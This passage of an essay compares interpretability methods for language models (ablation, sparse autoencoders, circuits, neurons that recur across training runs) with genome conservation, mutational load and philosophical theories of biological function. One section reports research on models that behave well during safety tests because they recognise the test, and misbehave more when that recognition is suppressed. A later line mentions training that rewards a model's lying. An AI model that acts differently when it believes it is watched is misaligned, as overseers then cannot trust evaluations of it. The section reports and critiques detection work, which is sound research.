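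This is a fair objection to treating any disconnected component as proof of an illusion. But the direction in the example is still an illusion, because its effect depends entirely on a value of $h_2$ that normal inputs never produce. Researchers should therefore split a direction into the part that later layers can read and the part they can't, then check whether the readable part varies on ordinary inputs. If it doesn't, the patch shows an effect that the network can be made to produce but doesn't normally produce.

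More freedom in choosing what to patch increases the danger. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed arbitrary nonlinear transformations of the activations instead of simple directions. They could then perfectly match randomly initialized language models to an algorithm for the Mary and John task, even though those models cannot do the task. A causal experiment can therefore produce a false positive as easily as a probe can.

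In cells, forcing a gene to make far more RNA than usual carries a similar risk. *Interrogating the noncoding genome in a high-throughput fashion* describes a screen that increased the activity of more than 10,000 lncRNA regions, one at a time, and found 11 that made cells resistant to a drug. These regions could be medically useful, since a tumour might become resistant in the same way. But the result doesn't show that any of them protects a cell at normal levels of activity. Removing the RNA from resistant cells would test that better.

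### Methods that include the test

Instead of finding parts first and testing them afterwards, some newer methods make the effect of removal part of the search. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits a network's weights into many simple components. For each input, small auxiliary networks assign every component $c$ a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the component by

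$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount. Training penalises changes in the output and also penalises high importance, so the method can call a component unimportant only if the output survives its partial or complete removal along with that of the others.

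Removing components jointly helps detect parts that back each other up. Suppose the method gave both parts in the fraud example an importance of 0. The warning would be $\min(1, r_a + r_b)$, which falls below 1 half of the time, so training would correct the mistake. But training could settle on importances of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each, since all of these preserve the warning and have the same total importance. The result would show that the pair matters, but not which part is responsible. So far, Bushnaq and colleagues have demonstrated the method mainly on small networks built to have known components.

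In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit has few connections. They gave the models simple coding tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do each task. They tested whether a circuit was sufficient by mean-ablating everything outside it, and whether it was necessary by ablating only the circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar ability.

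Passing both tests is strong evidence that a circuit is responsible for the behaviour on those inputs. But mean ablation still leaves the constant contribution of everything outside the circuit, so the circuit might not work if those parts were missing. The sparse models also take far more computation to train, and because they are new models, a circuit found in one does not show how an existing dense model performs the task.

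Redundancy makes it hard to define a correct circuit. A circuit is usually meant to be sufficient, necessary and minimal, where "minimal" means that it has no part it could do without. No circuit in the fraud example has all three properties.

| Proposed circuit | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ alone | Yes | No, because $b$ takes over | Yes |
| $b$ alone | Yes | No, because $a$ takes over | Yes |
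| $a$ and $b$ | Yes | Yes | No |

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned such criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. The circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand did well, while the circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the closest existing version of the testing it recommends. It also cites exhaustive searches of tiny networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, some of them in random networks. A circuit that passes a test may therefore be one of several that would pass, so a researcher who reports only the first has not shown that it is the right one.

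### Suppressing a representation of being tested

Developers have begun to use interventions like these when assessing their models. A model may behave well during a safety test because it recognises the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes how researchers tried to check for this by suppressing internal representations related to artificial or suspicious situations during tests of misbehaviour. They compared the effects with those of random vectors. In some cases the model misbehaved more often with the representations suppressed.

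The random vectors make it less likely that any disturbance of the same size would have had this effect, but they do not show what the suppressed representations contributed. A representation that is active in suspicious situations may also make the model cautious about fraud or manipulation, and a model without that caution could misbehave more even if it had never distinguished tests from ordinary use. To separate loss of caution from loss of test recognition, researchers could suppress the same representations in realistic conversations that contain a temptation to misbehave but no signs of a test. If misbehaviour rose just as much there, the loss of general caution would be the better explanation.

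## Conservation across species and recurrence across training runs

Over many generations, natural selection can act on effects too small for a laboratory experiment to detect. Biologists look for traces of this by comparing species. If a stretch of DNA has changed less since two species split than functionless DNA would have, selection has probably been removing mutations from it, and the DNA is called constrained, or conserved. Interpretability researchers have a similar-looking test, in which they train several networks and check which features appear in all of them. But networks trained separately have no common ancestor, and they can share a feature that none of them uses.

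### Counting the missing changes

A population of $N$ people has $2N$ copies of each base, because everyone inherits one copy from each parent. If each copy mutates with probability $\mu$ per generation, about $2N\mu$ new mutations appear at that position in each generation. A mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1 in $2N$ chance of eventually replacing every other version, since each copy is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. The rate at which neutral DNA changes is therefore

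$$2N\mu \times \frac{1}{2N} = \mu$$

Neutral DNA changes at the mutation rate, regardless of population size. Harmful mutations are less likely to spread, so DNA with a function changes more slowly.

Suppose two species differ at 30% of positions in DNA that is probably neutral, such as the remains of old transposable elements. The table uses invented counts to compare three other stretches of DNA with this reference.

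| Stretch | Length in bases | Expected changes | Observed changes | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 60 | 15 | 75% |
| B | 200 | 60 | 57 | 5% |
| C | 10 | 3 | 0 | 100% |

Selection appears to have removed three quarters of the changes in A. The small shortfall in B could easily be due to chance. C looks perfectly conserved, but ten neutral bases would all stay the same 2.8% of the time ($0.7^{10}$). The human genome contains about 300 million separate stretches of that length, so more than 8 million of them would look like C by chance.

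Comparing more species makes conservation easier to detect. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* (2010) compared humans with 33 other mammals, and a neutral base had changed 5.83 times on average across their family tree. The chance that such a base never changed is about $e^{-5.83}$, or 0.3%, so even one unchanged base is informative.

### Estimates from 5% to 12%

That comparison found constrained elements covering about 7% of the human genome. Lindblad-Toh and colleagues, using 29 mammals, estimated about 5% in 2011.

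Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, counted insertions and deletions instead of changes to single bases. In neutral DNA, the distances between neighbouring insertions or deletions follow a predictable distribution. Real genomes have more long uninterrupted stretches than this distribution predicts, and the excess gives an estimate of the amount of DNA that selection protects.

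The answer depended on which species they compared. Humans share about 111 million constrained bases with horses but only about 69 million with mice, which have diverged further from us. The researchers explain this by turnover, meaning that DNA gains and loses functions over time. In their model, the amount of DNA that is constrained in both of two species is

$$a\,e^{-bd}$$

where $a$ is the amount constrained today, $b$ is the rate of turnover and $d$ is the number of changes per neutral base that separate the species. For humans and mice, $d$ is 0.627. With their estimates of $b$, the two species would share about 86% of their constrained protein-coding DNA ($b = 0.24$) but only 21% of the rest ($b = 2.48$). Extrapolating to $d = 0$ gave 8.2% of the human genome, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%. Only 2.2% has stayed constrained in both humans and mice. The extrapolation assumes that the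 total amount of functional DNA stays constant, which the researchers admit they cannot formally justify.

The Zoonomia project later compared 240 placental mammals. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports the project's estimate that at least 11.6% of the human genome, or 332 million bases, is constrained. The project could identify about a third of these bases individually. Ponting cautions that the method did not account for differences in mutation rate between large regions of the genome. DNA that mutates slowly will look constrained even if selection does not act on it.

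All these figures are far below ENCODE's 80%. The details also fit the view that much biochemical activity is incidental. According to Ponting, 88% of the 15.6 million protein-binding sites that the Zoonomia researchers examined were not conserved, and the promoters and exons of human lncRNAs had almost no conserved bases.

Mattick and Dinger object that conservation is measured relative to a reference, and that biologists have only assumed that most transposable elements are functionless. If selection had in fact removed a third of the changes from the reference DNA in the example above, the true neutral rate would be 45%, and stretch B, which seemed neutral, would have lost 37% of its expected changes. However, Rands and colleagues got similar measures of divergence from synonymous sites, positions in genes where a mutation leaves the protein unchanged. The objection succeeds only if selection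 slowed change in both kinds of DNA by about the same amount, which seems unlikely.

### The mutational load argument

A separate argument for a small functional share doesn't depend on comparing species:

1. Everyone is born with new mutations, between 70 and 150 according to *The Case for Junk DNA*. The more of the genome is functional, the more of these mutations do harm.
2. Selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as they arise, or they will accumulate. This means that some carriers die young or have fewer children.
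3. To stop the population from shrinking, people must have enough children to make up for these losses.
4. People can only have so many children, so only so much of the genome can be functional.

Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, puts numbers on this. If $n$ is the number of functional sites and $\mu_{\text{del}}$ is the rate of harmful mutation at each, average fitness relative to a person with no harmful mutations is

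$$\bar{w} = (1 - 2\mu_{\text{del}})^n$$

and each person must have $1/\bar{w}$ children on average. The severity of the mutations drops out, because a severe one harms few people before it disappears while a mild one persists and harms many.

At the lowest rate of harmful mutation that Graur considers, an 80% functional genome would require 51 children per person, or 102 per couple. Graur assumes that a population could sustain at most two children per person, which limits the functional share of the genome to about 15%. The paper's PubMed abstract gives 25% instead.

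The lowest rate assumes that only 4% of mutations in functional DNA are harmful. Graur's empirical estimate is about 40%, and at that rate even a genome only 5% functional would require at least 12 children per person. Graur recognises that a limit this low must be false and infers that few mutations in functional DNA are harmful, but we could just as reasonably infer that the model is wrong.

Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, argue that it is. They point out that Graur counted both copies of each site, which halves the limit. Their main objection is to comparing the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations. If 5% of the genome were functional and two copies of a typical harmful mutation reduced fitness by 1%, the probability that a person has none would be about $e^{-320}$. Such a person will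 never exist, so the population doesn't depend on anyone having that many children.

They calculate instead how fit the fittest person among a billion is likely to be, relative to the average:

$$\frac{w_{\max}}{\bar{w}} \approx e^{5\sqrt{nus}}$$

Here $u$ is the rate of harmful mutation per site, $s$ is the loss of fitness from two copies of the mutation, and 5 is roughly how many standard deviations above average the fittest person would be. (Six would be closer for a billion people, but this makes little difference when $s$ is small.) If 80% of the genome were functional, the fittest person would have 1.8 times the average fitness for $s = 0.001$, which is easy to believe, and 6 times for $s = 0.01$, which is much harder to believe. Any limit on the functional fraction therefore depends on how harmful typical mutations are.

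The disagreement is partly about how selection works. If harmful mutations mostly kill people however healthy others are, as Graur assumes, a population needs extra births to replace those who die. If they mostly put people at a disadvantage to healthier competitors, the population can stay the same size while selection removes the mutations. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues take no position on how much of the genome is functional, and they think many criticisms of ENCODE are well founded. The measurements of constraint are better evidence than the load argument that only a small share of the genome is functional.

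### When conservation gives the wrong answer

Comparing sequences can miss functions that are recent or that don't depend on sequence, such as those of spacers. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* describes regulatory elements constrained specifically in primates. Data from 141,456 people showed that selection is still removing mutations from these elements in humans, so they are probably functional even though a comparison of all mammals could overlook them. Since lncRNAs had the fastest turnover of any type of element Rands and colleagues examined, a lack of deep conservation is weaker evidence against function in a lncRNA than in a protein-coding gene.

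DNA can also look constrained without being functional. When a beneficial mutation spreads quickly, the neutral variants next to it on the chromosome spread too, which geneticists call hitchhiking. Other variants in the region disappear, so people have unusually similar DNA there, as they would if selection were protecting it. Hitchhiking mainly distorts comparisons within a species. It doesn't change the long-term rate at which neutral DNA diverges between species, because it makes some neutral mutations more likely to spread and others less likely.

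For junk RNA, the most important mistake is to treat the conservation of DNA as conservation of the RNA transcribed from it. A catalogue might describe a 1,000-base lncRNA as partly conserved because 100 of its bases come from a conserved enhancer, even if the organism needs only the DNA. Conserved splice sites would be better evidence for the RNA, because they matter only if the cell transcribes the DNA. Matching mutations in paired bases would also be better evidence, because they preserve the RNA's folded shape.

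### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur in networks trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through five versions of GPT-2 with the same architecture and training data. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activity correlated with it most closely. A search through so many neurons will always find some correlation, so they repeated it after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. A neuron's excess correlation is

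$$\varrho_i = \underset{m}{\text{mean}}\left[\max_j \rho_{ij} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}\right]$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ of network $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}$ is its correlation with a random mixture. They called a neuron universal if this was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized GPT-2 were universal, compared with about 4% in the small one. Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active on medical text. Universal neurons also tended to have large weights, which suggests that these neurons matter, because weight decay would otherwise have shrunk their weights.

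Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested this by ablation. Setting the universal neurons, about 5% of the total, to zero substantially changed the model's predictions. They write that setting all the other neurons to zero had a minimal effect. It would be very surprising if GPT-2 could lose about 95% of its neurons with so little effect, so somebody should replicate the result before anyone relies on it. Recurrence helped to choose which neurons to test, but the evidence that the model uses them comes from the ablation.

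### One network, many dictionaries

If a latent appears in one SAE but not in another, the networks may differ or the SAEs may have divided up the same activations differently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated the second possibility by training SAEs on the same activations and changing only the SAE's seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

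Two SAEs trained on a small Pythia model shared 42% of their latents, while two with much larger dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some of these still had good explanations, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Each comparison used a single trained network, so the network's training cannot explain the disagreement.

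Korznikov and colleagues suggest a possible reason. They observed that an SAE's loss stops falling early in training, when its latents' directions are still close to their random starting points. The match between SAEs also depends on dictionary size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of about 93% between SAEs with only 15 latents.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable latents harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. At least in this model, a latent's stability across SAEs is some evidence that the model uses it, although an unstable latent could matter on rare inputs without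 much effect on the average loss.

They also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs lie in largely the same region of the activations. For example, one SAE might describe a plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set can reconstruct every point in the plane. But the nearest latents from the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match at the 0.7 threshold. The network may well use the plane even though no single latent is reproducible.

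Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about individual latents. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs should recover more of these features, beginning with the most common. For example, a very small SAE might have one latent for a tree next to a pavement. A larger one should learn "tree" and "pavement" separately, because it can then describe either one alone.

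They tested the theory on two models that convert text into vectors. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their latents. These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's, since common features could be stable while a large dictionary also contains many rare, unstable ones.

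| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | The network's seed | Architecture and training data | 1–4% of neurons |
| Paulo and Belrose | The SAE's seed | The network and its activations | 30–42% of latents |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | The SAE's seed | The network and its activations | 52% of latents in nearly every SAE |
| Peng and colleagues | The SAE's size | The network and the text | 70% of the smaller SAE's latents |

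The percentages use different definitions of a match, so they don't show that SAEs are more reproducible than networks. To compare two networks fairly, researchers should train several SAEs on each. If 42% of latents match between SAEs trained on the same network and 38% match between SAEs trained on different networks, most of the disagreement comes from SAE training.

Even a perfectly stable latent may be incidental. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that SAEs will find the features most common in the data, which may not be the ones the network uses.

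### Agreement without a common ancestor

Conservation is evidence of function because related species inherited their DNA from a common ancestor. Mutation would have made the sequences diverge, so selection has probably preserved the ones that stayed similar. Networks trained from different random seeds start with different weights, so any similarity they learn is convergence, like the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately.

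Convergent evolution is good evidence that a trait is useful, because it's hard to see how else two lineages could both have ended up with wings. Recurrence across networks is weaker evidence, because networks trained on the same data can all learn a feature that none of them uses. Suppose we trained ten copies of the earlier film-rating network on the same reviews. The words in a review reveal the film's age, so all ten could carry that information to their last layer and ignore it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites recent evidence that similarities between networks may ultimately come from structure in the data.

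Shared architecture can produce agreement too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models using centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. The trained models averaged 0.61, but untrained ones averaged 0.86. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) found that untrained vision networks with the same architecture but different seeds had 72–89% overlap in which images they placed close together. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that some similarity scores also rise with network size, even if the networks' activations are unrelated.

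It would be wrong to conclude that training adds nothing. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained networks agreed with one another far more than chance would predict, but on different things from trained networks. An overall similarity score can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need a control for each feature:

1. Train ten networks from different seeds and keep ten untrained copies with different random weights.
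2. Run the same text through all of them and extract features in the same way, with several SAE seeds for each network.
3. For each feature of a trained network, count its matches in the other trained networks and in the untrained ones. Directions in different networks aren't comparable, so a match should mean that two features are active on the same tokens.

A feature with matches in all nine other trained networks and nine of the ten untrained ones probably reflects the data or the architecture. If it still matches in all the trained networks but in none of the untrained ones, training reliably produces it. The networks might still not use it, since training could produce the same by-product every time. In a related control, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents fell sharply in a randomly initialised GPT-2. But they varied the SAE's seed, so their control doesn't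 show how often features recur across separate untrained networks.

A feature's absence from other training runs is also weak evidence that it is incidental. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier research in which small networks learned different algorithms for the same task. A feature essential to one algorithm may have no counterpart in another, much as a lncRNA can be functional in primates and absent in mice.

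### Features that survive further training

Models made by fine-tuning the same base model, or training it further, on different data do have a common ancestor. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) found that a language model and its fine-tuned versions used largely the same circuit to track which object was in which box. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane et al., 2024) found that SAEs trained on a base model often reconstructed the activations of its chat version well.

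Successive checkpoints of a single training run are also related as ancestor and descendant. Nandan and colleagues report that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, and over 90% in the last two layers. Only about 5% of neurons were universal at any one time, so these rates are much higher than chance.

It is tempting to say that whatever survives is under constraint. But conservation is only informative because unused DNA keeps mutating, and gradient descent has no steady supply of random mutations. If a weight has no effect on the error, then

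$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = 0$$

and the basic update leaves it exactly as it was. A useless feature could therefore survive because nothing in training disturbs it. Weight decay would eventually shrink it, but slowly. At the rate in the earlier example, 0.003% per step, 97% of an unused weight would remain after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) shows that internal differences can last with little visible effect. In each of 20 pairs, two networks with different early training histories received the same 10,000 updates. Their average accuracies were then almost equal, at 98.6% and 98.5%, but their activations retained a clear trace of their histories. Some of that trace may have mattered, because the paired networks disagreed on 2.7% of individual predictions.

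Fine-tuning can also destroy or alter unused features by accident, because features share weights. So their survival rate is probably neither 0% nor 100%, and researchers would have to measure it. They could ablate a base model's latents on a broad set of tasks to sort them into used and incidental ones, then fine-tune the model and compare the fraction of each group that survives. If 90% of used latents and 85% of incidental ones survived, survival would be very weak evidence that a latent is used. If only 30% of incidental ones survived, survival would triple the odds that a latent is used.

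Researchers could also supply the missing mutations by adding small random changes to the weights while training continues. Training should repair damage that increases the error and leave other damage alone, so unused features would gradually degrade. The rate at which known incidental features degraded would then serve as the neutral reference does in genome comparisons.

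## Whether training gives a network a selection history

The selected-effect theory sets the strictest criterion of function that biologists use. Networks did not evolve, so a sceptic might argue that it cannot apply to them:

1. A part has a selected-effect function only if a history of selection for one of its effects helps to explain its presence.
2. No part of a neural network has such a history.
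3. So no part of a neural network has a selected-effect function.

If this is right, interpretability researchers can identify only causal roles, and they could never say that a latent was malfunctioning. The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on what counts as selection and what happens during training.

### Selection without reproduction

On traditional versions of the theory, only things that copy themselves or get copied have functions. Weights don't reproduce, so on those versions the second premise looks true. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that requiring copying is arbitrary and that, to have a function, it is enough for one thing to last longer than another because of what it does.

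In the main example, from experiments in the 1960s, researchers covered one eye of a newborn kitten. Over the next few months, most neurons in its visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye, and this continued after the patch came off. Covering both eyes did not have this effect, so disuse alone can't explain it. The researchers inferred that synapses, the connections between neurons, compete, and that active ones displace inactive ones. Synapses have no offspring, but some survive because they carry visual information, and Garson concludes that this is their function.

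The traditional theory is appealing because it explains why a part exists, separates functions from lucky accidents (a nose holds up glasses, but that isn't its function) and allows for malfunction. The argument for this extension is that a history of retention does all of this as well as a history of reproduction, so anyone who accepts the traditional theory should accept the extension too.

An obvious objection is that this account would give functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but withstanding erosion is not the function of their hardness. Garson first replied that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of survival, and that scattered rocks don't. Critics then pointed out that rocks tumbling down a mountain do affect one another. In a 2024 paper, Garson therefore required the members of a population to be of the same type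 and to affect one another's prospects by using a common resource. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains no resource by doing so.

Brandon Conley, one of these critics, would keep the requirement of copying and give synapses a function indirectly, because the mechanism that selects them is a product of evolution. Something similar might work for networks, since engineers copy training procedures that have worked before. The weights would then get their functions from the training procedure, and the second premise would matter much less.

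### Whether the parts of a network compete

Garson's theory also excludes some kinds of learning. Under Hebb's rule, a connection between two neurons gets stronger when one often activates the other. Garson thinks this cannot create a new function by itself, because a connection can strengthen without competing with any other. We therefore need to know whether gradient descent makes the parts of a network compete or strengthens each one separately.

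A small example suggests that they can compete. Garson writes about brains, so applying the theory to weights is an inference. Suppose that several parts contribute to one output, whose correct value is always 1. Each part has an incoming and an outgoing weight that start out equal, and its strength $s_i$ is their product. Each unit of strength adds $c_i$ to the output. With a small step size $\eta$, each update changes the strength by about

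$$\Delta s_i \approx 2\eta\, c_i s_i \Big(1 - \sum_j c_j s_j\Big)$$

The term in brackets is the remaining error, which all the parts share. Whenever one part reduces it, the others grow more slowly. The table shows where training ends if two parts, A and B, both start with a strength of 0.01 and A is twice as effective as B ($c_A = 1$, $c_B = 0.5$).

| Parts present during training | Final strength of A | Final strength of B |
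|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| A only | 1.00 | – |
| B only | – | 2.00 |

B becomes about 20 times as strong without A. B stays weak in the first run because A has already removed most of the error, much as the covered eye's synapses disappear because those of the open eye are active. The remaining error is a plausible candidate for Garson's common resource.

B does still grow in the first run, so one could object that A has not really outlasted it. Weight decay removes this objection. If weights shrink at a rate $\lambda$ and the remaining error is $e$, the update becomes

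$$\Delta s_i \approx 2\eta\, s_i\,(c_i e - \lambda)$$

A stops growing when $e = \lambda$. At that point the bracket for B is $0.5\lambda - \lambda$, which is negative, so B shrinks towards zero. Ecologists call it competitive exclusion when one species drives out another that depends on the same food.

Some parts of a large model compete less directly. A feature for French verbs and a feature for long division reduce the error on different text. They may still compete for room if their directions overlap, but this could be very weak competition. Garson accepts that being a population is a matter of degree, so on this view some features would have functions much more clearly than others.

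*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) similarly describes training as strongly directed selection among the many patterns that random starting weights happen to contain. The example above shows that such selection can't explain where a part's contribution first comes from. A part with a strength of exactly 0 never grows, because each change is proportional to its current strength, so training amplifies contributions that the random weights were already making, however small.

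*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the related objection that theories using selection to explain what internal states represent can't also explain how representation first arises, because they assume a system that already uses its states as representations. This limits what a selection history can explain, but it doesn't show that networks lack one. Organisms have a selection history even though natural selection doesn't explain why a particular mutation first occurred.

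### Directed change

Gradient descent differs from natural selection in several other ways.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Mutations, which happen whether or not they would help | A calculation of which small change would reduce the error |
| What varies | Many organisms alive at once | The parts of a single network, in most training runs |
| How a successful variant spreads | Its carriers have more offspring | Its weights grow |
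| When the environment or data test a change | After it happens | Before it happens, and again at later steps |

Philosophers have discussed the direction of change more than any other difference between training and natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, acknowledge that weights do not change at random but consider this irrelevant. They argue that training and natural selection both optimise something, so both provide a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also counts gradient descent as selection and compares its bias to that of selective breeding. The comparison is loose because a breeder picks from existing animals, whereas gradient descent never produces the alternatives it rules out.

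A better defence starts from what the theory requires, which is that an effect of the part explains why the part is there. Suppose that a weight $v$ carries an activation $a$ to a later unit. The basic update is

$$v \leftarrow v - \eta\, a\, \delta$$

where $\delta$ is how much the error would rise for each unit added to the later unit's input. If $a = 2$, $\delta = -0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, then $v$ grows by 0.002. If the later unit has no influence on the error, $\delta$ is 0 and $v$ doesn't change. To explain why $v$ grew, we have to mention what the activation does to the error.

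Evolution and training differ in timing. Evolution keeps what has already worked, while a gradient only predicts what will work, and the prediction is reliable only for small steps. A single update would therefore provide very little selection history. Thousands of updates provide more, because each new gradient depends on how the current weights perform, and training tends to reverse changes that made the error worse.

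On Garson's theory, the second premise is therefore false for any part that grew at the expense of others because it reduced the error. The premise remains true if functions require literal copying, but nobody has given a good reason to require copying that wouldn't also rule out functions for synapses. This doesn't mean that everything in a trained network has a function. Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to a "weight configuration" according to its role in minimising the error, which is too coarse to tell which parts have functions, because a whole configuration includes its by-products, just as a whole organism includes the sound of its heart.

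### What training selects for

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has a theory that doesn't require a population. Williams (2025) applies it to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Shea holds that an outcome counts as a success rather than an accident if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilise the behaviour that produces them. The stabilising process can be natural selection, a contribution to the individual's survival, or learning from feedback. For example, a frog's habit of snapping at small, dark, flying things became stable because those things were usually flies, which are food. Catching a pellet is therefore a failure, even if it is small, dark and flying.

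Training is clearly a kind of learning from feedback, so Shea's theory applies easily. Shea's theory also fills a gap in the causal-role theory, which leaves the experimenter to decide which capacity matters. Training history determines this independently of the experimenter's interests.

The answer depends on the stage of training. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" correctly predicts what people write but names the wrong capital. Pre-training stabilises success at prediction, since it would reward a false continuation if that were the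 most likely one. Human feedback can stabilise success at giving correct answers, because the people comparing them may reject one for being false.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions that it fulfils by doing so, such as making true statements. They are less sure than Goldstein and Levinstein that training involves selection, beyond the choices people make in designing any artefact, but they think learning may be enough to give a model functions. They argue that human feedback can supply ultimate functions and suggest, more tentatively, that pre-training sometimes can too. For example, a model trained only on records of Othello games may acquire the function of predicting legal moves, because following the rules is the most efficient way to predict the next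 token.

Researchers have built such a model. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could identify the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and that editing those activations changed the moves it predicted. Williams would say that the model's overall task is still to predict tokens, but accepts that an internal part could have the function of matching the world as a means to that. This seems the right way to treat parts. A heart's function is to pump blood, even though selection favoured hearts only because pumping helped animals survive and reproduce. Similarly, a feature could have the function of tracking a square on the board even though training measured only errors in predicting moves.

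### Weights, activations and a network made by chance

An activation lasts for one pass through the network, so training can't retain it. RNA transcripts are short-lived too. Selection acts on DNA according to what its transcripts do, and later generations make new transcripts from the DNA that survives. Similarly, training changes weights according to what activations do, and the changed weights produce new activations on the next pass. A direction in the activations therefore has a history only through the weights that write to it or read from it.

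In the earlier film-rating network, the activation for a film's age had an outgoing weight of zero. While that weight is zero, the gradient on the weights that produce the activation is also zero, so training cannot be maintaining the signal because of its effect on the rating. An SAE could still learn a latent for the film's age, but the latent's selection history would come from training the SAE, not the network.

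Suppose that a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model. The two networks would give the same output for every input and respond identically to every ablation, so they use the same features by the working definition of "used". By the selected-effect theory, however, only the trained network's features have functions, because the random network has no selection history. The heart of the accidental double that Millikan discusses lacks a function for the same reason. A downloaded copy of the trained model differs from the random network because its weights result from the original training.

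There is no fact about what the chance network's outputs are for. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550. According to the bank, this number measures creditworthiness because the programmers trained SmartCredit to match human credit assessors' judgements. With other training data, the same program could have learned to evaluate political affiliation. A chance duplicate of SmartCredit would also print 550, but it would have no training history to settle what the number measures or whether it was a mistake.

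An auditor who wants to know whether removing a latent will stop a model from lying can ignore this difference. The auditor needs the selection history to answer other questions, such as whether training rewarded the lying or produced it as a side effect of some other change. If training rewarded the lying, retraining with the same feedback would probably bring it back.

### Effects too small to matter

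Selection does not explain many parts of a genome, because variants can also spread or disappear by chance, a process called drift. Drift is stronger in populations with a small effective size, $N_e$, such as humans, for whom Palazzo and Lee use a value of 10,000.

A formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura shows how much difference this makes. If one copy of a mutation lowers fitness by a fraction $s$, its chance of eventually replacing every other version, relative to a mutation with no effect, is about

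$$\frac{4N_e s}{e^{4N_e s} - 1}$$

| Cost of one copy | Relative chance if $N_e$ is 10,000 | Relative chance if $N_e$ is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 81% | Practically zero |
| 0.005% | 31% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 7% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

A mutation that makes human cells produce a slightly wasteful RNA may spread almost as easily as a neutral one, although selection would eliminate it from a much larger population. Palazzo and Lee point out that selection in humans is also insensitive to small benefits, so an RNA has to help quite a lot before selection can preserve it.

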